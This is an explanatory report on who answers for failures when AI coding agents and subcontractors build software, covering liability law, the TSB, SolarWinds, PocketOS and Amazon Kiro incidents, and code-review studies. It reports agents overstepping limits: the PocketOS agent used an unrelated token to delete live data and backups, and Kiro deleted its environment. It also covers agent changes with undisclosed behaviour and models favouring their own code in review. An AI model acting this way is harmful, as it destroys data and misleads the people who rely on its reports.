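The bank's duty to its customers is the most immediate. If it debits an account twice for one instruction, the customer did not authorise the second payment. EU and British payments law generally requires the bank to refund such a payment by the end of the next working day, even if its dispute with the vendor is unresolved.

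None of these laws lets the bank recover its $9 million from the rest of the chain. Suing the subcontractor for negligence would also be difficult. In English law and in many American states, a company generally cannot recover a purely financial loss from a business it has no contract with, although there are exceptions. The bank has to rely on its contract with the vendor, subject to the liability cap.

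The legislation places almost no direct duties on the subcontractor, even though its engineers are closest to the agent's work. Lawmakers expect the bank and the manufacturer to impose the necessary checks on the subcontractor. This works only if those two companies know which checks they need and write them into the contracts.

### Whether deployers should answer for their agents

These laws leave open whether a company that deploys an AI agent should answer for everything the agent does. In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that it should, and that the law should treat the AI as the deploying company's agent. A company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name, and they argue that it should not escape that responsibility by using software for the same work. Otherwise, replacing staff with AI would both save employers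 money and free them from blame for mistakes.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check them. Providers of coding tools also rely on users to check the output, but their business customers have agreed to do so by contract. That puts those customers in a weaker position than someone harmed by a search summary.

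Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule may make some uses of AI unprofitable, but they argue that the law need not accommodate systems that people cannot trust.

The rule is harder to apply when several companies are involved. A reader commenting on the essay asked who is liable if one language model writes a code change, another approves it, and the software then fails. If the deployer is the company that set the agent its task, the subcontractor is liable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, would instead make whoever runs the model responsible, which could mean the model provider when the model runs on the provider's computers. Both proposals hold the deployer responsible, but the bank might have to claim against a different company under each.

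The comparison with human agents has limits too. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the legal definition of agency, a consensual relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under their control. A coding agent cannot consent in the legal sense. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Desai and Riedl prefer technical solutions, such as having an AI agent explain what it plans to do before it acts, to new rules modelled on human agents. If the subcontractor's agent had announced that it would remove the comparison with recent payments, the engineer would at least have had a reason to ask what that step was for.

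Courts may also hold AI suppliers liable alongside the companies that use the AI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* discusses Mobley v. Workday, a US case about software that screens job applicants. The court reasoned that the software could function as the employer's agent, which suggests that the software's supplier might be directly liable.

Reed and colleagues argue more broadly for sharing responsibility. They say it is fair to hold a company responsible for a risk only if it knows about the risk and can control it, and in an AI supply chain the knowledge and the control often belong to different companies. They would keep the user of the AI mainly responsible, but also give developers and integrators duties based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. They would also require companies to share much more information about risks. Microsoft funded the research,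 although their proposals would place more duties on companies like Microsoft.

Reed and colleagues also argue that responsibility for human agents and machines already depends on which risks someone could foresee and what precautions they took. Employees are an exception, because an employer usually has to pay for their negligence at work however carefully it supervised them. Schneier and Sanders's rule would treat AI agents much like employees.

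Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system, for now, by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The agent that deleted the duplicate check would probably fail this test, because a careful engineer would have found out what the check was for before deleting it. But that would not settle whether the subcontractor, the tool provider or the model provider should pay.

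The two positions are easier to reconcile if one rule covers claims by outsiders and another covers claims between the companies in the chain. A customer whose account the bank has debited twice needs one company that must pay promptly, and a deployer rule provides one. If customers first had to prove which company knew about a risk, they would depend on records that only those companies hold. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves according to knowledge and control.

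## What happened when layered software chains failed?

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its business to a new computer platform over one weekend. Customers then struggled to reach their accounts online, by phone and in branches, and the bank did not return to normal until December. TSB had relied on a supplier, which relied on 85 other companies. British regulators later published what some of the companies involved had told one another. The case shows how companies in a chain check each other's work, but it predates coding agents, so it doesn't show how well anyone reviews AI-written code.

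### TSB and its supplier

When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB still rented its main systems from Lloyds Banking Group, its former parent. Sabadell expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a version of its own platform, Proteo. Two of Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as Sabis, would design, build, test and run the British version. Sabis was therefore TSB's services vendor, although both belonged to the same group.

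Sabis had never managed British subcontractors, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB, but it had to coordinate 85 of them. Eleven of these supplied critical or important functions. Sabis answered to TSB for the work of all 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contract with any of them.

TSB drew up a list of 22 risks to the project by December 2016 and never changed it. None of them explicitly covered Sabis doing the job badly. One explanation from Slaughter and May, the law firm that TSB's board hired to investigate, is that because Sabis belonged to TSB's owner, TSB did not assess it as it would have assessed an outside company (*TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, Computer Weekly).

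The schedule made checking harder. Sabadell wanted the move finished by the end of 2017, and TSB's planners worked backwards from that deadline. When the project fell behind, TSB announced a new target, the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved the new plan. That plan soon slipped too. Test phases that should have run in sequence ran at the same time or shrank, and the last tests finished the day before the board decided to go ahead.

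### The data centre that nobody tested

The platform ran in two new data centres. Both were meant to serve customers at the same time (an "active-active" arrangement), so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. Around the end of February 2018, Sabis proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed.

They left the test out because some services were already live in the data centres and a test could have disrupted them. But the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) explains that they did not consider the risk of leaving it out. They saw the choice as purely technical, so they did not document it or take it to the committee that was supposed to decide such questions.

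The specification called for two identical data centres, but some of their settings differed. TSB (2019) named this as a key cause of how widely the disruption spread. Testing only one data centre, however thoroughly, could not have revealed the difference. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the full test would probably have found the problem that made online and mobile banking unavailable. The Prudential Regulation Authority was more cautious and described a lost opportunity to find some of the errors.

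TSB might also have found the difference by comparing each data centre with its design documents, but it had not insisted on having them. It had agreed to accept records of the settings instead, which could not show whether Sabis had followed the design, and in February 2018 it stopped asking for a full set of those. TSB therefore gave up this check at about the same time as the practical one, although dropping either made the other more important.

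The final test report arrived on the afternoon of 17 April. It noted that testers had not run the online services in both data centres together, but the memo summarising the tests did not mention this explicitly. A board member would have had less than a day to find the point in the full report and recognise why it mattered.

### The assurances that TSB accepted

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, shows how assurance that Sabis was ready passed from the subcontractors to TSB's board.

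| Date in April 2018 | Who gave the assurance | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 April | Four subcontractors that Sabis considered critical | Their own expectations, mostly with tasks or tests still to finish |
| 5 April | Sabis, in a letter to Abarca | Its test results so far and replies from three of the four |
| 17 April | Abarca, in a statement to the board | Sabis's confirmation |
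| 18 April | The board, in approving the next steps | A 972-page memo that included Abarca's statement but not Sabis's letter |

Sabis asked the four subcontractors for confirmation on 4 April and wrote its letter the next day. Some tests were unfinished, but Sabis wrote that it felt comfortable that "we will not find any cause for concern". It expected no trouble getting the fourth reply, which arrived on 10 April. The same day, the board agreed to give Lloyds notice, which ended TSB's right to a copy of the old platform.

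In the one paragraph of his statement about Sabis, Abarca repeated that Sabis would have done what its contract required before the move, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not ask for an updated letter after the tests ended or find out whether Sabis had questioned its subcontractors' replies. He had run Sabis's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015.

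The Prudential Regulation Authority described these assurances as, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation rather than statements of fact about finished work. It also rejected the idea that Abarca could rely on the subcontractors having suitable contracts. Even if a flow-down clause requires a subcontractor to test its work, someone still has to check whether it did.

In the earlier calculation, three independent checks together missed only 2.7 per cent of faults. If the second and third checkers only confirm that the first has reported, the board may feel better protected because it has three signatures, but the chain misses 30 per cent of faults, the same as one check alone.

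TSB's board had other evidence. TSB listed nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and expert reviews. Outside consultants had written over 40 reports, some on the quality of the code. The board also disputed parts of Slaughter and May's findings and maintained that nothing it saw had suggested disruption on this scale. The transfer of customer data worked, with every account correct to the penny.

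But some of this evidence was weaker than it appeared. Several internal reviews were narrow or described the situation on a single date, and nobody seems to have discussed those limits with the board. The early launches had also produced warnings. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write found that some incidents came from faults that testing had missed, including incorrect settings. TSB did not formally reassess Sabis after that, and expected the platform to mature before the main move.

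### Who paid for TSB's failure

The disruption reached all 550 of the bank's branches and about 1.9 million customers. In its annual results, TSB (2019) put the cost for 2018 at £330.2 million:

| Cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Compensating customers and putting errors right | 125.2 |
| Extra staff and advisers to repair systems | 122.4 |
| Fraud and operational losses | 49.1 |
| Income given up, mainly waived fees and charges | 33.5 |

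TSB provisionally recovered £153 million from Sabis, about 46 per cent of the total. That share is far above the roughly 22 per cent at which careful review became worthwhile for the vendor in the earlier hypothetical case. But Sabadell owned both companies, so the payment moved part of the loss from one subsidiary to another. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted that the commercial interests of TSB and Sabis were substantially aligned. Earlier sections argued that badly divided losses can discourage checking, but TSB's chain failed to check properly even though its main companies shared the same interests.

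In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million after 30 per cent discounts for agreeing to settle. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* points out that the regulators fined the bank because they had no power to penalise Sabis.

In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised Sabis properly. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. The fine was about a tenth of his income for the year before the move.

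This resembles a moral crumple zone in that one named person was penalized for a failure with dozens of contributors. The resemblance is limited because Abarca had real control. He was the executive responsible for the relationship with Sabis, and he could have asked for better evidence or told the board he did not have it. An engineer at a small subcontractor who approves a coding agent's change seldom has that much power.

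### SolarWinds and the valid signature

TSB accepted letters as proof that another company had done its checks. Software companies also give each other a more technical assurance, the digital signature. An attack on SolarWinds in 2020 showed the limits of such signatures.

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion product monitors computer networks. Its customers relied on it to check its own updates before release. They could confirm that an update came from SolarWinds by checking its signature, which works in three steps:

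1. The maker runs the finished file through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint.
2. The maker uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature and sends it with the file.
3. The customer calculates the fingerprint again and uses the maker's public key to test whether the signature matches.

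If the signature matches, someone with the secret key signed this exact file and nobody has altered it since. The customer can't tell from the signature what happened to the file before it was signed.

The attackers, whom the American government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into SolarWinds' build system, which turns source code into the program that customers install. Their malware substituted an altered file during the build and then restored the original. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, because it treated whatever the build produced as its own work.

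Code review could not have caught this, because the malicious lines never appeared in Orion's shared code. Comparing the source with the finished program might have caught it, for example by building the same source twice on separate systems and checking that the results matched. SolarWinds later adopted a method of this kind.

Up to 18,000 customers installed affected updates between March and June 2020. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. FireEye, a security firm and Orion customer, discovered the malware that December while investigating a theft from its own systems. For about nine months, every customer that checked the signature on an affected update correctly found it valid, but the check did not protect them from the malware.

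SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Both cases concerned what SolarWinds had told investors about its security, so neither let customers recover the cost of cleaning up.

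Suppose the hypothetical subcontractor signed its payments module after the agent deleted the duplicate check. The signature would be valid, and it would prove that the bank had received the faulty module unaltered. Unlike the SolarWinds malware, the deletion would be visible to anyone who compared the old and new code.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Coding agents can also cause damage without submitting any code for review. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Crane.

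The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a secret code that lets a program give commands to another company's service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

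In nine seconds, one command deleted the live data and the backups stored with it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the weekend helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had written its own safety rules, but neither stopped the command. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the services that carry out its commands must enforce limits. Crane says Railway let a single request destroy live data without confirmation, kept backups in the same place as the originals, and issued tokens that could do anything.

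Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side, which is that its system processed the request as it would have processed one from any script, because the request carried a valid token. The two accounts agree about the command and the token but differ on several other points.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a weaker token? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
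| Were there other backups? | None newer than three months that PocketOS could recover | Yes, Railway kept disaster backups at another site |
| Was deletion reversible? | No | Not by this route, although the same action in Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| Did PocketOS get its data back? | Only the old copy, at the time of writing | Yes, all of it |

The accounts disagree partly because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening within an hour. It also reports that a three-month gap remained, which contradicts Railway. That gap matches the one in Crane's post, so that detail may date from before the recovery.

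Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement, according to The Deep Dive. If Cursor's standard terms applied, PocketOS had agreed to evaluate what the tool did and to have safeguards in place before letting it run commands without confirmation. Crane contacted a lawyer, but doesn't report any offer of payment from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane places great weight on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text available to it, so the explanation may not match whatever produced the command. The record of the command is more reliable evidence.

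Each company had some reason to think a safeguard existed elsewhere. PocketOS thought the token worked only for web addresses, and it relied on Cursor's guardrails. Railway assumed that anyone who sent a command with a valid token meant it. Like the signature on Orion, the token proved less than people needed to know. It showed that the command came from someone with access, but not that a person had thought about the deletion.

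PocketOS could have protected itself better. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a recent copy stored with another company would have saved most of the bookings. But Railway also had a warning from another customer, who asked for help in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deleting a volume this way was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

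After Crane's post spread widely, Railway changed the rule so that deletions through its API also take 48 hours to become final. This fix does not depend on anyone reviewing the agent's commands in time, which would have been hard to do in nine seconds.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

A similar failure happened inside Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their spending, stopped working for 13 hours in a single region in China.

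The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to fix a problem. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer's account had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that Kiro by default asks for permission before it acts. Amazon also called the event very limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

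Both accounts can be true because they are mostly about different things. The newspaper described which step brought the service down, and Amazon described why nothing prevented that step. Whether to call the outage user error depends on what one expects of the tool. A person with the same excessive permissions could have deleted the environment, but a careful engineer would probably have looked for a less drastic fix first.

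Amazon's label of "user error" also matches providers' terms, which make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. In this case Amazon was both provider and user, so the label had no effect on who paid. If an outside customer had lost a service this way, the label would have been an argument against compensating that customer.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon would not have needed the extra reviewer if narrower permissions had been enough. The rule addresses the gap the Financial Times described, in which one engineer and one agent could change a live service without anyone else reviewing the change.

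### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Who or what made the change | Who was expected to check it | Who answered for it | Was the work outsourced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | Sabis and its subcontractors | Sabis, then TSB | TSB and its chief information officer, with a contribution from Sabis | Yes, to a company in the same group |
| SolarWinds | Attackers in the build system | SolarWinds | SolarWinds, to its shareholders | No, customers bought a standard product |
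| PocketOS | A Cursor agent | No one, once the agent had the token | Railway restored the data, and PocketOS helped its customers | No, PocketOS used the agent itself |
| Kiro | An Amazon agent | The engineer using it | Amazon | No, Amazon did the work in-house |

In the first three cases, someone treated a sign of approval as if it were the check itself. TSB's board had a statement from its chief information officer, Orion's customers had a signature, and Railway had a valid token. All three were genuine, but the people who relied on them assumed they covered more than they did. Doing the same check more carefully would not have helped, because the Orion signature, for example, would have passed every time a customer verified it.

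The missing safeguard was usually known and fairly ordinary. TSB had planned to test both data centres, Railway already delayed deletions in its dashboard, and Amazon normally required a second approval. Because each safeguard existed on paper or in another part of the system, its absence may have been harder to notice.

The cases differ most in who answered for the failure. TSB's regulators could require it to explain itself and could fine a named executive because he had formally accepted responsibility for the supplier. PocketOS's customers had no such regulator. They got help from a founder who worked through the weekend and a hosting company under public pressure.

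These cases are a poor guide to how often layered checking fails, because they became known through their failures. They also match the bank's chain imperfectly, and none involves AI-written code that passed review at one company and then failed at another. TSB is the only case in which a client outsourced building its software, and it did so within its own corporate group. Clorox's dispute with Cognizant involves two unrelated companies but concerns a help desk. The two agents did their damage by acting directly on live systems, with no pull request for anyone to review.

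## How many faults do human and AI reviewers catch?

TSB's board, SolarWinds' customers and Railway all relied on checks that covered less than they thought. Even a completed review misses some faults, and how many depends on who does it, how large the change is and what the reviewer knows about the software's purpose. Nearly all the measurements come from open-source projects or companies reviewing their own code, so applying them to the bank's chain is an inference.

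### What researchers knew before coding agents

Before agents, studies at Microsoft and Google described code review as a quick exchange between a few people rather than a formal inspection. One of the Microsoft studies found that large changes attract a smaller share of useful comments, according to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*

According to *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects in 2014 and found more later defects where reviewers had looked at fewer of the changes or taken little part in discussing them. But *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), which used their data and added some from Google's Chrome browser, could not reproduce the effect of participation. A module's size, earlier defects and number of authors predicted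 later defects almost as well on their own as they did with measures of review added.

Who reviews the code may matter more than how much review it gets. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies in which defects were more likely after release when the reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well.

### Who reviews agent-written changes

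In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. Only 39 per cent had a recorded review. To compare agents with people, they then looked only at projects with changes from both, where 71 per cent of the agent-written pull requests had a recorded review.

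| | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those, reviewed by AI alone | 58% | 53% |
| Of those, reviewed by people alone | 8% | 25% |
| Of those, reviewed by both | 34% | 22% |

People took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of all the agent-written changes and 31 per cent of the human-written ones, if the last two rows are added together. The 8 per cent therefore understates how often people reviewed agents' work. Their comments differed more than their rate of participation. About a third of their comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent or another automated tool, compared with 6 per cent on human-written changes. The rest ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

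More recent data suggest that projects have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars and changes from both agents and people. They retrieved 2,860 and followed their histories to February 2026, counting only merged changes and only human review. In May 2025, 34 per cent of the repositories with agent-written changes merged all of them without human review. By February 2026, 13 per cent did. Over roughly the same period, the share of all merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half to about 12 per cent, close to the rate for human-written changes.

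Much of this review is not independent. On average across projects, the pull request's own author was the only person in the discussion for 40 per cent of agent-written changes and 22 per cent of human-written ones. Someone else took part for 25 per cent of agent-written changes and 48 per cent of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that what these figures mean depends on who counts as the author. The engineer who gave the agent the task is a second reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. The second reading seems closer in the bank's case, because the subcontractor's engineer and the agent started from the same few lines in a ticket and could share the same misunderstanding.

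An engineer may review a change without leaving a record on GitHub, for example by reading the code in an editor before opening the pull request or going through it with a colleague on a call. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss such reviews and reveal little about how carefully anyone read the code. Records can also overstate human review, because some comments posted from a person's account come from a tool.

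### Approval of agent and human changes

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests that the same maintainers handled in five repositories in the first half of 2025. Someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agent-written pull requests and 53 per cent of the human-written ones. About 95 per cent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged.

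The gap was much wider among unapproved changes. Maintainers and authors merged 61 per cent of the human changes, with authors usually merging their own, but only 12 per cent of the agent changes. Almost all of these agent changes came from Devin, which submits work through its own account and needs someone else to merge it. With tools such as Codex and Claude Code, the person running the agent can often merge its changes, and Qi and colleagues found that projects accept those changes much as they accept a maintainer's own work. An engineer at the subcontractor would probably also be able to merge the agent's changes.

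A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean worse code. In one repository, Devin proposed deleting two lines, got no approval, and closed its request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, and another contributor approved it within seven minutes.

Approval doesn't show that a change is sound either. Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged changes that an agent had claimed would make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. After one of these changes, a component that limits how often each client may send requests began letting blocked clients through once more than 1,024 were active.

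This is the closest measured parallel to the bank's case, where a speed improvement also removed a safeguard. But Qi and colleagues chose the 30 partly because they were easy to run, so the results don't show how common such side effects are.

### How CRBugBench tests review agents

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench to measure how many known bugs a review agent finds. It works in five steps:

1. They selected popular, active open-source projects in five programming languages.
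2. They looked for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Half are bugs that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge. The other half came to light after the merge, and the researchers traced each one back to the pull request that had introduced it.
3. For each bug, they recreated the repository as it stood when the faulty change was awaiting review. They deleted all later history so that the agent could not look up the fix.
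4. The agent receives the change with its title and description, but no hint that it contains a bug. It can explore the repository and run code, and it then writes a list of findings with the most serious first.
5. Three AI models judge whether any finding matches the known bug, and the majority decides.

The score is recall within the top five findings:

recall@5 = (changes whose known bug is among the agent's first five findings) / (all changes tested)

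The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 changes from 98 repositories. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, scored 71.9 per cent in July 2026. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have come out since July, so the current best score is probably higher.

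| Model | Found, of bugs that reviewers caught before merge | Found, of bugs that people noticed after merge | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Every model did worse on the bugs in the third column, which matter more to the bank because they had got past whatever human review the project did.

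Yang and colleagues also state that people alone catch 50 per cent of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 per cent. Their benchmark includes equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed, so the 50 per cent figure follows from the design and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The benchmark also leaves out every bug that nobody has noticed yet.

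Even so, Claude Opus 5 could review all 200 of the subcontractor's weekly changes for about $600. The subcontractor's reviewers had time to read only 40 of them carefully, which would catch perhaps 14 per cent of all faults. If Claude did as well on these changes as on the bugs in the third column, it would catch more than four times as many faults as the reviewers.

### Results on proprietary code

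It would probably do less well on the bank's module. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, each with far more files than a typical open-source project. The agents' results fell by up to 25.5 per cent on these tasks.

One reason is that only 23 per cent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 per cent in the open-source tasks. The others required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running the software. After allowing for other differences, the odds that an agent caught a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds for a hidden one. If an agent caught half the hidden bugs, it would catch about 72 per cent of the visible ones. But visibility explained only a fifth of the fall. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, but they could not have seen the private code.

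The agents opened the file containing the bug in 96 per cent of runs but identified the bug in only 56 per cent. They seldom ran the code, and they sometimes accepted the author's claims about it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had written, in both a comment and the pull request description, that it worked as intended.

The bank's deletion would be hard to catch for the same reasons. The changed lines do not show why the comparison mattered, and the description gives a harmless reason for removing it.

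### What recall leaves out

An agent can score well on recall and still waste its users' time, because recall doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the benchmark measured only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others might have been real faults, trivial remarks or mistakes. With 200 changes a week, the subcontractor would have about 1,250 findings to sort. At two minutes each, sorting them would take 42 hours, more than the 30 hours its reviewers have.

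*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers tend to criticise correct code. It adds that more elaborate instructions can strengthen this tendency and can lead a model to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar were also concerned about false alarms from AI review, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025).

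A team could ask for only the most serious finding on each change. That would cut the list to 200 items a week but lower Claude Opus 5's recall on the bugs noticed after merge from 64 to 36 per cent.

### Whether an AI review helps the human reviewer

Many teams would give the agent's findings to a person who makes the final decision. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this arrangement with 29 experienced developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Each developer reviewed up to three small programs with planted faults, each under a different condition: no AI review, a review by GPT-4, or a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers prepared the last kind of review themselves but presented it as AI-written.

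| Help given | Share of planted faults found (median) | Distinct lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 484 |
| Review by GPT-4 | 50% | 371 |
| Review listing every planted fault | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4 found 42 per cent of the planted faults on average. Developers kept most of what GPT-4 reported but found hardly any other planted faults themselves. Their reviews contained more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

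GPT-4 is now far behind the best review agents, so this experiment is weak evidence of how many faults a current agent would report. Its more lasting result is that developers with an AI review concentrated on the lines the review mentioned, while those without one looked at more varied parts of the code. The figure of 82.1 per cent for people and agents together is based on the assumption that people still find what they would have found alone. If the agent's list draws their attention away from the rest of the code, the combined result could be closer to the agent's own. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has finished reviewing.

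The experiment also measured human review directly, which few studies have done. Developers working without help found half the planted faults in programs of at most about 500 lines that required no special knowledge. Most of these faults made the code harder to maintain rather than making it fail, so the figure isn't a general catch rate for bugs. It is still well below the 70 per cent assumed for a careful review in the earlier calculations.

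### Whether a model misses its own mistakes

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found an AI review on 8.8 per cent of them. In 84 per cent of those cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. They could count only reviews that carried a recognisable signature, so the true number of AI reviews is higher. The 8.8 per cent share is also lower than Duma and colleagues' figures suggest, partly because they studied only popular projects.

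Some developers distrust this arrangement. In a survey of 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026), one respondent worried that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

There is some evidence that AI models favor their own code when they review it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote fixes for real software issues and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. They rated their own fixes higher than identical ones attributed to another model. A generous rating could matter a great deal where a tool approves changes below a set level of risk.

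A biased model may still find many of its own errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them, and returned each solution either unchanged or corrected. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Model that wrote the program | No review | Claude reviewed it | Codex reviewed it |
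|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex failed 33 problems. It repaired 21 of those programs when it reviewed its own work, and Claude repaired 26. Claude failed only ten problems, and each reviewer repaired three of those programs. There is no sign that a different model could spot Claude's mistakes more easily, but ten cases are too few to rule it out.

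Codex also broke 13 of Claude's working programs by editing code in response to false alarms, which made the results of this pairing worse than with no review. The reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than whether it came from another company. However, these were short competition problems with complete instructions, so the reviewers never had to infer what the program was for.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a clearer benefit from combining models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also discarded one set of results because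 he could not confirm that a model had produced them. Because he planted the errors, the experiment does not directly test whether Claude overlooks the kind of mistake it makes itself.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that using different models adds little by itself. On CRBugBench, the combined reviews from three different models found slightly fewer bugs than three combined reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol.

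If the vendor in the bank's chain runs a second tool on the subcontractor's code, it should therefore choose a strong one rather than rely on the brand being different. A second model may catch logic errors that the first missed, but it is no more likely to detect a violation of an unwritten rule about duplicate payments.

### When reviewers lack the client's context

Very little research measures review between a client and its vendor, or across several companies. *An Empirical Investigation of Pull Requests in Partially Distributed BizDevOps Teams* (2021) examines such review in an insurance software project with developers on site and in other locations. Some worked for a company that appears to have been an outside vendor. The study predates coding agents and does not report how many faults reviewers caught.

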